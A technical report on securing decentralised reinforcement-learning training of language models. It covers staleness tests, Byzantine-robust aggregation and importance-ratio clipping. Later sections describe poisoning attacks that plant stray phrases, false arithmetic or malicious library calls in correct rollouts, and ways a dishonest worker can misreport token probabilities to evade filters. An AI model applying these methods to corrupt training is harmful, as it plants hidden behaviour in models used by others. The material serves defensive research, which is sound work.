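For maths problems with known answers, a verification pass and a recomputed reward are much more efficient than replication. This changes when the reward comes from something the validator can't run, such as a robot, licensed software or a website available only in some countries. The validator can still check that the required model chose each action, given what the worker reports seeing. But if the worker invented the web page or the success message, the whole rollout can pass.

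A second worker with access to the same environment can check the report. If the environment always responds the same way to the same actions, the second worker only needs to replay the recorded actions and compare the responses and the reward. This takes much less compute than generating a second rollout because the worker doesn't need to run the model.

If the environment is partly random, the organiser has to compare averages instead. Suppose two honest workers each make 16 attempts at a task with a 50% success rate. The difference between their observed success rates has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, so a false report of 100% would stand out but a false report of 65% would not. Over 25 such tasks, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to about 3.5 points, so a worker who always adds 15 points is easy to detect.

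## Telling stale rollouts from malicious ones

Comparing two workers' answers makes sense only if both used the same version of the policy. In an asynchronous run, workers often use different versions because new weights take time to arrive and long answers take time to generate. INTELLECT-2's trainer finished a step about every 22 minutes. A worker that needed 40 minutes to download the weights and 30 to generate its answers would be more than three steps late without being malicious.

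A stale rollout can look like a tampered one, because a policy's samples are on average more probable under that policy than under any other. INTELLECT-2 requires the end token to have a probability above 0.1. Suppose an old version of the policy gave that token 0.12 and the current version gives it 0.08. An honest worker's rollout that ended there under the old version would fail if the validator used the current weights. The tests for unusually improbable tokens have the same problem.

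### How much delay is harmless

Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with delays of up to four steps. Its reward rose along the same curve as in synchronous training. Templar Research compared grail, whose rollouts could be up to eight steps old, with a baseline that generated fresh rollouts for every update. The two learned at similar rates and scored about the same on three maths benchmarks. This was a single run, although Templar Research reports that five internal runs with the same settings ended at nearly the same level.

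Whether a longer delay destabilizes training depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, gave the rollout workers new weights at intervals of 8, 16 or 32 updates and tried four learning rates. On Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, training stayed stable when the interval times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. With an interval of 32, training collapsed after 320 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ but was still stable after about 1,400 at 8 × 10⁻⁸. Some of the runs that later collapsed improved at first, so a short trial of a longer delay can be misleading.

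These thresholds don't carry over directly to other runs. INTELLECT-2 made eight updates per step, so rollouts two steps old were 16 to 23 updates behind. A synchronisation interval of about 40 would give the same average lag. The product of that interval and INTELLECT-2's learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ is nearly four times the level at which the Llama models collapsed, yet INTELLECT-2's model improved. INTELLECT-2 used a different model and put extra limits on its updates. Organisers therefore need to find the safe delay for each setup, and doubling the delay will probably mean halving the learning rate.

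Other results suggest that heavy reuse of old data does some harm. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for every algorithm tested when the trainer made 16 updates from each batch instead of 4, although 80–95% of the tokens still fitted the current policy. *BAPO* (2025) found that greater staleness made GRPO less stable and made the variety of the model's answers shrink faster. But *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse to a particular class of tokens in low-scoring answers and finds useful training signal in the rest of the stale data.

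Simple comparisons of fresh and stale rollouts can exaggerate the harm from staleness. In the logs that *DORA* (2026) analyses, 58.9% of fresh answers were correct, compared with 55.6% of answers one step old. But the stale answers were also 47% longer, because hard problems take longer to answer. The accuracy gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty.

### Testing the version label

The validator can avoid confusing delay with tampering by judging each rollout against the version that supposedly wrote it.

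1. Every rollout carries a version label. In INTELLECT-2, workers ask a central counter which step needs rollouts and generate for that step.
2. The validator runs its usual checks with the labelled checkpoint, not the current one.
3. It computes the probability of the same text under neighbouring checkpoints.
4. It compares the total log-likelihoods.

If v is the labelled version and u a neighbour, the comparison for an answer of T tokens is

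$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log\pi_v(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})-\log\pi_u(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right]$$

This is a standard likelihood-ratio test, in which a positive Δ supports the labelled checkpoint and a negative Δ supports the neighbouring one. The published accounts of INTELLECT-2 and grail don't describe using it across checkpoints, though grail does compare token probabilities with those of the correct checkpoint.

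Suppose an honest answer has 1,000 tokens and the average gap is 0.02 nats (natural-log units) per token. Each token is on average only about 2% more probable under the labelled version, which is too small a difference to detect from one token. But the total gap is 20 nats, so the whole answer is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as probable under the labelled version.

Short answers give much weaker evidence than long ones. When two policies are nearly identical, the variance of Δ is about twice its mean, which gives the approximate error rates below.

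| Tokens | Average total gap | Likelihood ratio at that gap | Chance that the wrong version scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 nat | 2.7 | 24% |
| 200 | 4 nats | 55 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 20 nats | 485 million | 0.08% |
| 5,000 | 100 nats | 3 × 10⁴³ | Negligible |

The validator can add up Δ over several short answers from the same worker. Twenty 50-token answers are as informative as one 1,000-token answer, provided they all came from the same version.

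The validator should also require a margin before it rejects a label. If the label is true, the chance that a given neighbour makes the text at least K times as probable is at most 1/K. A margin of 10 nats therefore limits false alarms to one in 22,000 for each neighbour tested, however long the answer is. The validator must compute all the probabilities itself with the same software, because the workers' own values are too unstable for such a fine comparison.

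A gap of 0.02 nats may be optimistic for versions one step apart. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98% of the weights, at the precision workers use, were unchanged even after eight steps. If the gap were 0.0002 nats, it would take 100,000 tokens to accumulate 20 nats. For small changes, the gap grows with the square of the distance between the models, so telling apart versions ten steps apart could take a hundredth as many tokens. Failing to distinguish two nearly identical versions does little harm.

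The comparison also can't detect most tampering. If an attacker inserts ten tokens that each have a probability of 0.001 under both versions, both log-likelihoods fall by 69 nats, and the drop cancels in Δ. The validator still needs the checks in step 2, which can detect text that is improbable under the version the rollout is labelled with. If a rollout fits none of the stored versions, the worker may have altered it, used another model, or used a version older than any the validator has kept.

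The number of versions to keep depends on the permitted delay. If the organiser accepts rollouts up to K steps old and validators may need another V steps to check them, they need

$$K+V+2$$

versions, including one older neighbour for the oldest permitted label. With K = 4 and V = 1, that is seven. Seven full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take 98 gigabytes. Storing one full copy and six of Miahi and Belilovsky's 140-megabyte patches would take about 15. INTELLECT-2's relay servers kept only the last five versions, partly to save space, but a worker could keep an older copy on its own disk.

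All this assumes that every worker uses a version from one shared sequence. A node in RL Swarm can't apply the test, because it doesn't have the sender's weights. A low probability under its own model may just mean that the two models differ. If a worker changes weights while writing an answer, the test also needs a separate label for each part.

### When a policy update arrives late

A late policy update is harder to judge than a late rollout. The trainer can compute an old rollout's gradient with the current weights, but a late update contains a gradient already computed with old weights. Three methods from the theory of asynchronous training judge such an update by comparing it with something else.

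Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, proposed Kardam, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the model moves. If g is the new update, g′ the last one that the server applied, and θ_t and θ_{t−1} the last two versions of the model, the server computes

$$\frac{\lVert g-g'\rVert}{\lVert\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}\rVert}$$

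The filter proposed by Damaskinos and colleagues divides the difference between a worker's new gradient and the last one by the distance the model moved, and rejects the update if this ratio is too high compared with the workers' recent ratios. Suppose the model moved by 0.1 and the last gradient had length 1. An honest gradient that differs from it by 0.05 has a ratio of 0.5, while an attacker who reverses the gradient and multiplies it by ten has a ratio of 110. But an honest gradient computed several versions ago might differ by 0.3, for a ratio of 3, and also be rejected. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that the filter removes unusually fast and slow honest workers.

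Kardam also limits how often the same workers can contribute, so that at least f + 1 of any 2f + 1 consecutive accepted updates are honest. Without such a limit, an attacker could keep sending updates while the honest workers are delayed. Damaskinos and colleagues proved that a method which limits neither delays nor consecutive updates from one worker can't withstand even one attacker. Kardam's guarantee holds only if fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine. With ten honest workers and an assumed f of 3, it still discarded 20–28% of the gradients.

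Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, found a much bigger drawback in their own tests, where Kardam blocked every malicious gradient but also nearly 99% of the honest ones. They attribute this partly to attackers sending long runs of updates, which Kardam assumes cannot happen.

Zeno++ instead compares each update with a gradient v that the server computes from a small trusted dataset. It rescales the update to the length of v and accepts it if

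$$\gamma\langle v,g\rangle-\rho\lVert g\rVert^2\ge-\gamma\epsilon$$

where γ is the learning rate and ρ and ε set how strict the test is. With the published settings and a v of length 1, an update passes if it points within about 95° of v. If v is shorter than about 0.31, everything passes, even an update in the opposite direction, though the rescaling keeps it short.

The guarantee for Zeno++ assumes no limit on the workers' delay or the number of Byzantine workers. In experiments, Zeno++ still made progress with eight Byzantine workers out of ten, but it rejected about half of the honest gradients. The server used 2,500 trusted images, and training on those alone gave poor results. In reinforcement learning, the trainer's own rollouts could serve as the trusted data, though the gradient v computed from them would be noisy when successes are rare.

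Yang and Li (2020), in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, do without trusted data by waiting until there are enough updates to compare. The server assigns each worker to a buffer and averages the updates in each buffer. Once every buffer has at least one update, the server combines the averages with a robust rule such as the median and empties the buffers. An attacker that sends updates very quickly can corrupt the average in its own buffer but can't add updates to the others.

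With the median, tolerating r Byzantine workers requires 2r + 1 buffers. Fifteen workers in five buffers can therefore include two Byzantine workers, or 13%. With fifteen buffers, they could include seven, but the server would have to wait for every worker. Very slow workers count towards the same limit as attackers, so two of them would reach it in the five-buffer example. If a buffer stays empty for too long, the server discards what it has collected and redistributes the workers that are still responding.

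| Method | What it compares a late update with | Byzantine workers tolerated | Trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kardam | The last applied gradient, allowing for how far the model moved | Fewer than a third | None |
| Zeno++ | The server's own recent gradient | Any number | A small dataset, or the trainer's own rollouts |
| Buffered aggregation | Averages of other workers' updates | Fewer than half as many as there are buffers, including very slow workers | None |

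The experiments used fixed datasets, not reinforcement learning, where a late update also reflects rollouts that an older policy chose to write.

### Discarding, down-weighting and banning

A strict limit on staleness excludes people with slow machines or connections. It can also change what the model learns, because the longest answers tend to arrive latest. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that rejecting rollouts by their total delay could bias training towards shorter, easier problems. The paper separates delay during generation from delay while a finished rollout waits to be used. An organiser needs to count both when deciding whether to train on a rollout, but it would be unfair to penalise a worker for the second.

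A loose limit on staleness lets an attacker choose which policy to sample from. Suppose the version from eight steps ago writes a certain false claim in 2% of its answers and the current version does so in 0.5%. An attacker who samples from the old version gets four times as many false claims for the same work, and can still submit them with a truthful label and valid proofs. The organiser can restrict this choice by assigning the version and setting a deadline. INTELLECT-2 partly restricted it by making each worker's prompts depend on the step number, so a worker couldn't simply relabel its answers for another step.

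The response should depend on what the validator finds.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The label fits and the delay is within the limit | Train on the rollout, perhaps with less weight |
| The label fits but the delay is too long | Discard it without a penalty |
| Another stored version fits clearly better | Discard it and record an anomaly |
| No stored version fits | Discard it, and ban the worker if a reliable proof also fails or the problem recurs |

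Kardam reduces an update's weight as its delay τ grows. Damaskinos and colleagues tested formulas including 1/(1 + τ), which gives a contribution four steps old 20% of its normal weight, and e^(−0.2τ), which gives it 45%. Both look too severe for rollouts in a run like INTELLECT-2, where four steps of delay did no measurable harm in the small test. They would also reduce the weight of the hardest problems. Importance ratios correct for delay more precisely because they depend on how much the policy has changed, not just on the number of steps.

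A wrong label should rarely lead to an immediate ban. An honest worker that submits 128 rollouts in each of 100 windows sends 12,800. If validators tested each one against two neighbours with a margin of 10 nats, the bound would allow about one false alarm. Banning a worker only after several anomalies in one window is much safer, and resembles how grail treats its less reliable test. Templar Research plan to let that test tolerate a controlled amount of deviation from the expected policy.

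INTELLECT-2's published rules are less clear about late rollouts. Jaghouar and colleagues write that outdated rollouts were "typically rejected or discarded", and that a worker whose file was rejected lost its place and part of its deposit. If the same penalty applied to late files, an honest worker could have lost money because of a slow connection.

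## What importance-ratio clipping filters out and what it lets through

After a rollout passes the validator's checks, the trainer computes the ratio of each token's current probability to an earlier one and ignores some tokens whose probability has changed too much. This step is called clipping. Whether it also screens out foreign rollouts, meaning text that the required model did not write, depends on which earlier probability the trainer uses.

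### The four cases

Clipping comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced, and GRPO took it over. For a token with importance ratio ρ and advantage Â, the trainer maximises

$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\right)$$

The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. PPO averages the result over all tokens, while GRPO averages it within each answer and then over the group.

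With the usual ε of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. A token always produces a gradient if its ratio ρ is inside this range, but otherwise only if the smaller of the two terms still contains ρ.

| Advantage | Ratio | Term the trainer uses | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1.2 | 1.2Â | None |
| Positive | Below 0.8 | ρÂ | Yes, with a weight below 0.8 |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | 0.8Â | None |
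| Negative | Above 1.2 | ρÂ | Yes, with a weight of ρ and no upper limit |

In the two cases without a gradient, the token's probability has already moved more than 20% in the direction training would push it, so the trainer stops pushing it further. In the other two, it has moved in the opposite direction, and the trainer pushes it back.

In the original experiments, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping. They used seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

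The last row of the table shows the dangerous case. For example, a token in a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 might have a probability of 0.001 at the start of a training step. If earlier updates in the same step, made from other answers, raise that probability to 0.1, the token's ratio becomes 100. The trainer then pushes its probability down with a weight of 58, compared with 0.58 for a token in the same answer whose probability has not changed.

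### INTELLECT-2's second bound

Jaghouar and colleagues ran into this problem while preparing INTELLECT-2. The loss and the gradient would suddenly spike, and the model would then collapse, particularly when it was large. They traced much of the trouble to the open case and added a second bound, δ:

$$\min\left(\min(\rho,\delta)\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\right)$$

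INTELLECT-2 used δ = 4. For a negative advantage and a ratio above 4, the term becomes the constant 4Â, so the token produces no gradient. The token with a ratio of 100 therefore drops out of the update. A token with a ratio of 3 still counts, with three times the normal weight. Nothing changes for positive advantages because the first bound already applies at 1.2.

*Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already proposed the same bound, under the name dual-clip PPO, for a game-playing system trained on data from many different policies.

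Jaghouar and colleagues kept δ well above 1.2 so that training could move quickly away from bad answers. Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, got better results with a bound of 1.2 on models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They also stopped tokens with a positive advantage from producing a gradient when their ratio was below 0.8. On three maths competitions, the smaller model averaged 20.7%, compared with 17.5% under ordinary GRPO. It solved 55.3% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 49.7% under GRPO and 53.3% before any training. In tests that removed individual bounds, most of the gain came from closing the open case. Their method also beat dual-clip PPO with a bound of 3. The best bound for INTELLECT-2 might be different, because its model is much larger.

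The second bound made INTELLECT-2's training much more stable, but gradients still grew gradually. In trial runs, the randomness of the model's answers began to rise after about 150 steps, shortly before the model collapsed. The team also capped the length of every update at 0.1, which delayed these failures but did not eliminate them.

### One inserted token, two denominators

INTELLECT-2's trainer took the denominator of ρ from its own policy at the start of each training step, not from the worker. Every token therefore had a ratio of 1 in the first of the step's eight updates, so clipping had no effect. In the other seven, the ratio measured how far the policy had moved since the step began.

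Suppose an operator inserts a token into a correct answer, and the trainer's policy gives that token a probability of 0.001. The answer's advantage is 1.

- **The trainer's policy in the denominator.** The ratio starts at 0.001/0.001 = 1, and the token counts in full. Because it is so improbable, it even pushes harder on its own output score than an expected token would.
- **The generating policy in the denominator.** The operator inserted the token deliberately, so the true probability of its appearing was 1. The ratio is 0.001/1 = 0.001, and the token has a thousandth of the normal weight.

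Even with the second denominator, clipping does not remove the token, because a token with a positive advantage and a low ratio still produces a gradient. The low ratio protects the model by giving the token a small weight. Clipping would remove the token if the answer had a negative advantage, but an attacker who wants to teach the model something needs a positive one.

Jaghouar and colleagues followed the design of verl, an open training library whose documentation has since listed this pattern as a common mistake. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, explains that the pattern treats rollouts as if the trainer's policy had generated them. That is inaccurate even without attackers, because a rollout may come from older weights or from software that calculates probabilities differently.

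### Methods that use the generating policy's probabilities

The simplest correction is to put the generating policy in the denominator of the clipped ratio, as *COPC* (2026) does in its basic description of asynchronous training. But this can also exclude tokens from honest contributors. If an old version of the policy gave a token probability 0.2 and the trainer's policy gives it 0.3, the ratio is 1.5 before the training step begins. If the advantage is positive, clipping removes the token's gradient.

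Decoupled PPO avoids this by using two ratios. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, noticed that the "old" policy does two separate jobs: it corrects for who generated the data, and it limits how fast the policy changes. They gave each job its own policy. With μ for the generating policy, π_s for the trainer's policy at the start of the step and π_θ for the current one, the objective for a token is

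$$w\,\min\left(r\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\right),\qquad w=\frac{\pi_s}{\mu},\quad r=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_s}$$

If the probability later rises from 0.3 to 0.33, w is 1.5 and r is 1.1. Clipping depends only on r, so the token still counts, with a total weight of 1.65.

Hilton and colleagues tested the idea on 16 video games by artificially delaying the data. When they used the recent policy for both jobs, as INTELLECT-2 does, even a small delay made training highly unstable. Using the generating policy for both slowed learning at small delays. With separate policies, performance hardly dropped until the data was about eight iterations old. INTELLECT-2's own small test showed no harm from delays of up to four steps, so the problem is probably less severe for language models than for the games.

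Decoupled PPO is now in regular use for language models. *AREAL* (Fu et al., 2025) uses a version of PPO adapted to stale data and reports training up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems, with equal or better final results. *Sherpa* (2026) uses the AREAL system with the decoupled objective. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026), a survey of seven open training frameworks, lists decoupled PPO and INTELLECT-2's two-sided clipping among the methods developers have adopted.

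**Truncated weights.** A small μ can make w very large, so many trainers use min(w, C), where C is a constant, often about 2. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed this cap to correct for differences between generation and training software. They found that one program could give a token a probability of 1 while another, with identical model parameters, gave it 0. The cap doesn't change low weights, so the inserted token keeps its weight of 0.001.

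Killian (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a cap that tightens as the model becomes more confident in a token. Killian also found that raising very small weights reduced accuracy on new problems. An organiser worried about foreign text has another reason to leave those weights small.

**Sequence-level ratios.** *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO, replaces the token ratios by one ratio for the whole answer. As *HISPO* (2026) sets out, this is their geometric mean, and every token in the answer gets the same weight:

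$$s=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\right)^{1/T}$$

This dilutes the evidence of an inserted token. In a 1,000-token answer where one token has a ratio of 0.001 and the rest have a ratio of 1, s is 0.993. That is below GSPO's clipping range (Liu and Chen used 0.9996 to 1.0004), but the answer still produces a gradient because its advantage is positive. The inserted token gets a weight of 0.993, almost a thousand times the 0.001 it would get from its own ratio.

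Templar Research chose GSPO's ratio for grail because it gave smoother updates than token ratios. GSPO's ratio averages over all the tokens in an answer, which would also have helped the operators who leaked solutions in the first few tokens, by diluting those tokens' effect on the ratio.

The evidence on GSPO's stability is mixed. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-3* that reward collapsed under GSPO in a test with rollouts up to eight steps old, but grail, which used a much smaller model, learned steadily with GSPO at a similar delay. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO with a version that keeps the clipping but drops the importance weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This suggests that GSPO works mainly by limiting how much the policy changes, rather than by correcting for which policy generated the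 text.

**Masking.** A trainer can also drop mismatched tokens entirely. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), which describes the training of a trillion-parameter model, introduced a method called IcePop that discards a token's gradient if its ratio is too low or too high. Senghaas and colleagues adopted it for INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model. Their ratio divides the current policy's probability by the one recorded during generation, and the weight is

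$$M(\rho)=\begin{cases}\rho & \text{if } 0.5\le\rho\le5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They also drop the whole rollout if any token has a ratio below 0.00001. They report that runs could crash after several days without a correction for the difference between the two programs.

If the reported probabilities are accurate, this mask gives the inserted token zero weight. The rest of the answer stays in the batch because a ratio of 0.001 is not low enough to discard the rollout.

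Li describes stricter filters that reject whole answers. One rejects an answer if the product of its token ratios is too high, and Li recommends it when the extreme samples are likely to be garbage or adversarial. But an inserted token with a truthful denominator makes the product too low, so the filter also needs a lower bound. The filter also penalises long answers. If every token has a ratio of 1.1, ten tokens give a product of 2.6 and a hundred give about 13,780.

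Li's alternative is to reject answers whose geometric mean ratio falls outside a narrow range, such as 0.999 to 1.001. This would catch the single inserted token in answers of up to about 6,900 tokens if all the other ratios were exactly 1.

Some filters remove only answers with a negative advantage. The documentation of Swift, another open training library, describes a mask that removes such an answer if it is far from the current policy. A correct answer with foreign text in it would always pass.

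These methods have had mixed success even against mismatches that no attacker caused. The abstract of *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that truncated importance weights improved training and kept it stable when the generating model's parameters were heavily rounded. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that truncation and masking sometimes only delayed a collapse. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) points out that these methods can only suppress samples that already exist, and may discard useful ones.

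### When the worker reports the probabilities

The INTELLECT-3 team could trust the recorded probabilities because it generated the rollouts on its own cluster. In an open run, workers would have to report the probabilities themselves, and a dishonest worker could lie about them in two ways.

In the first lie, the operator hides an inserted token by reporting the probability that the required model gives it, 0.001, instead of the true value of 1. This returns the ratio to 1. The operator can compute that probability with one pass over the finished answer, the same pass that produces a valid TOPLOC proof.

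The second lie increases the token's weight. If the operator reports 0.0002, the ratio is 5, the highest that INTELLECT-3's mask allows. The table shows the weight of the inserted token at the start of a training step, for a positive advantage and a 1,000-token answer.

| Method | Truthful report | Report of the required model's probability | Report chosen for the greatest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
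| Trainer computes the denominator | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clipped ratio with the reported denominator | 0.001 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Truncated weight, C = 2 | 0.001 | 1 | 2 |
| GSPO ratio | 0.993 | 1 | About 1 |
| INTELLECT-3's mask | 0 | 1 | 5 |

In the original form of decoupled PPO, w has no cap, so reporting a probability of one in a billion would give the token a weight of a million. Even with a cap of 5, an operator who supplied 10% of the tokens and inflated all their weights to the cap would have 36% of the total weight. Using reported probabilities can therefore make a run less secure than INTELLECT-2's method, which gives workers no control over the weights.

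grail's validators check that the reported probabilities match those of the correct checkpoint. This stops the second lie, though only after the trainer has used the rollouts. It does nothing about the first, because the operator reports exactly the value that the validator expects. An operator who truthfully reported 1 for the inserted token would fail.

It is safer for the organiser to compute the denominator with the checkpoint named on the rollout. A validator that runs that checkpoint over the answer already has these probabilities and could pass them to the trainer with little extra work. INTELLECT-2's validators inspected only a sample of the data, so the organiser would have to run the checkpoint on the rest separately.

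Recomputing the values corrects for delay and prevents inflated weights, but the inserted token again has a ratio near 1. It also loses the one advantage of reported values: they record what the worker's software calculated. An organiser could accept a reported value only when it is close to the recomputed one. The tolerance would then limit how much a worker could gain by lying.

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Li and Liu, 2025) argues that in honest systems, clipping can control errors caused by the trainer's own updates, but not large mismatches from other sources. To find out whether the worker really sampled a token, the validator needs to test the sampling itself, for example with reproducible random numbers, as in the second version of TOPLOC.

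### A limit on each step, but not on the direction

INTELLECT-2's bounds limit how much any one token can contribute to an update. In a group of sixteen answers, no advantage exceeds 3.87 in size, so a token's weight is at most 1.2 × 3.87, or 4.6, if its advantage is positive, and 4 × 3.87, or 15.5, if it is negative. These limits apply to each token regardless of who sent it, whereas centred clipping shortens a contributor's whole update. INTELLECT-2 and grail also averaged the loss over tokens instead of answers, so a 10,000-token answer had five times the total weight of a 2,000-token answer with the same advantage.

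Clipping only loosely limits how far a token's probability can move. *UP* (2026) describes the remaining room for a negative token as the distance to the lower bound, beyond which the update is zero. But the trainer checks the ratio before each update, so one large update can carry the probability well past the bound. Updates from other tokens can also move it, because they share the same parameters.

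Even a strict limit would allow a steady attack to succeed. Suppose attackers insert the same token in many correct answers at every step, and clipping holds the rise in its probability to exactly 20% per step. Each new step takes the latest policy as its starting point, so the increases compound. After k steps, the probability is

$$0.001\times1.2^k$$

This reaches 0.49 after 34 steps, which would have taken about twelve and a half hours at INTELLECT-2's pace.

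Clipping also can't detect a worker who submits only selected answers without inserting anything into them. If the policy makes some unwanted claim in one correct answer out of fifty, the worker can make the claim fifty times as common in its submissions by choosing only answers that contain it. If the worker uses up-to-date weights and reports truthfully, the ratios are all close to 1 under either denominator.

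## Correct rollouts that carry unwanted content past the filters

If the reward depends only on the final answer, a worker can put almost anything into the reasoning before it. Training reinforces these additions too, because every token gets the same advantage as the answer. Blagoev and colleagues built four attacks that exploit this weakness without falsifying a reward or tampering with anyone else's weights.

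### Four attacks on small models

Most experiments had four nodes, one of them malicious. There was no central trainer, so each node updated its own copy of the model from everyone's rollouts. Each step used 32 prompts with 12 rollouts per prompt, and a prompt and its answer could total at most 1,024 tokens. The nodes made one update per batch, so every importance ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect.

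For maths, the nodes trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For coding, they trained the Coder version of the same model to solve maths questions with short Python programs. A rollout scored 1 if its answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Blagoev and colleagues used five random seeds and also attacked a 3-billion-parameter model. They measured the attack's success as the share of the honest nodes' answers to held-out questions that contained the unwanted content.

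| Attack | Type of run | What the attacker submits | Effect on the honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray phrase | Horizontal | Correct solutions that begin "All hail to the thief" | Nearly all answers contained the phrase within 20 steps |
| False equation | Vertical | Solutions in which 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 makes 5 | Over 50% success after 20 steps |
| Code injection | Horizontal | Working programs that call an unnecessary library | Some programs ran the attacker's functions |
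| Long answers | Vertical | The longest correct answers the attacker can find | Answers became longer |

Attack success rates reached as high as 100% within 50 steps. The wording of the stray phrase seems to matter little, because one variant put the nonsense words "Gleeb Glorp Glub" at the start of every sentence.

These success rates use a strict definition. They exclude cases where some honest models wrote 2 + 2 = 3, and programs that imported the attacker's library without calling it or called functions the library did not contain. An import alone could be enough to do harm, however, since Python runs a library's code on import.

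The code attack clearly lowered the honest models' rewards, and the stray phrase lowered them slightly. The false equation made the models much worse at questions that involve 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 but had no significant effect on other questions, so an organiser who looked only at the average score could easily miss this attack.

On the 3-billion-parameter model, success still passed 50% after 20 steps, but most attacks took longer to work. The code attack did poorly, perhaps because the larger model soon corrected the bad code. The long-answer attack did much better than on the smaller model.

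### How hard a poisoned share pulls

Suppose a share p of a group's rollouts is poisoned and scores 1, while the rest score 0. The mean reward is p and the variance is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

Each poisoned rollout's advantage is therefore √((1 − p)/p). Multiplying by the share p gives the combined pull of the poisoned rollouts:

$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves the same identity for correct answers in general, and *Goldilocks RL* (2026) finds the same factor in the size of the gradient from one prompt. Other things being equal, the policy learns most from a prompt when half of its answers to that prompt are right.

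The pull is greatest, at 0.50, when half of the group is poisoned. One poisoned rollout in sixteen has a pull of 0.24, almost half of that maximum, and poisoning a fifth of the group gives 0.40, or 80% of it.

The attack weakens when honest answers are correct more often, because the mean reward rises and the poisoned answers exceed it by less. If honest answers are correct with probability h, the mean reward is μ = p + (1 − p)h, and the pull becomes p√((1 − μ)/μ).

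| Poisoned share | No honest answers right | 40% right | 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 1/5 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Blagoev and colleagues did a similar calculation with honest rewards drawn from a bell curve. They concluded that the attack is still strong at an average honest reward of 0.4, even with few poisoned answers. From the table, this appears more true when the poisoned share is large. At h = 0.4, a single poisoned rollout in a group of sixteen keeps only 29% of its original pull, while poisoned rollouts that make up half the group keep 65%.

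But honest models may improve too late, since the stray phrase spread within 20 steps, while the models were still learning the task. Once a model writes the phrase in both right and wrong answers, comparing answers within a group does not discourage it. A false equation, by contrast, often leads to a wrong final answer, so honest training might gradually remove it after the attacker leaves.

### Answer keys and smaller malicious shares

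The attackers in these experiments know the right answers. Blagoev and colleagues point out that an attacker could take them from the dataset, the internet or a model that already does the task well. Without a reliable key, some poisoned answers are wrong, and training then pushes the model away from the unwanted content. If poisoned answers are right with probability a, the net pull is

$$\frac{p(1-p)(a-h)}{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}},\qquad \mu=pa+(1-p)h$$

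If the malicious share is a quarter and honest answers are right 40% of the time, an attacker with a perfect answer key exerts a pull of 0.23. The pull falls to 0.15 if the attacker instead uses a model that is right 80% of the time, and to zero if that model is no more accurate than the honest workers. The attacker's answers must therefore be more accurate than the honest ones, which is easy to achieve on school maths and harder on problems that no available model can solve. A worker that can run the marking program also has this advantage, since it can discard its wrong answers before submitting.

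The formula does not explain why vertical attacks still worked at low malicious shares where horizontal ones failed. In a vertical run, an attacker with a share p of the workers controls a share p of the groups and can get a pull of 0.5 in each, which averages 0.5p over the batch. In a horizontal run the average is p√((1 − μ)/μ), which is larger when μ is below 0.8. A likelier reason is competition from honest answers. Every honest solution without the stray phrase trains the model to begin another way, but few honest solutions mention 2 + 2, so the attacker supplies most of the training on that sum.

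Some runs unintentionally increase a vertical attacker's share of the batch when they filter rollouts. In RL Swarm's training method, as Amico and colleagues describe it, a node discards shared rollouts with zero advantage and samples from the rest. INTELLECT-2 likewise trained only on groups with varied scores. An attacker can ensure that the scores in its groups always vary, so that none are discarded. If a quarter of the groups are malicious and half of the honest groups have identical scores, filtering raises the malicious share from 25% to 40%.

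### Checking each token

When all nodes have the same model, a recipient can use one forward pass over an incoming answer to check that every token is among the model's 50 most likely at that position.

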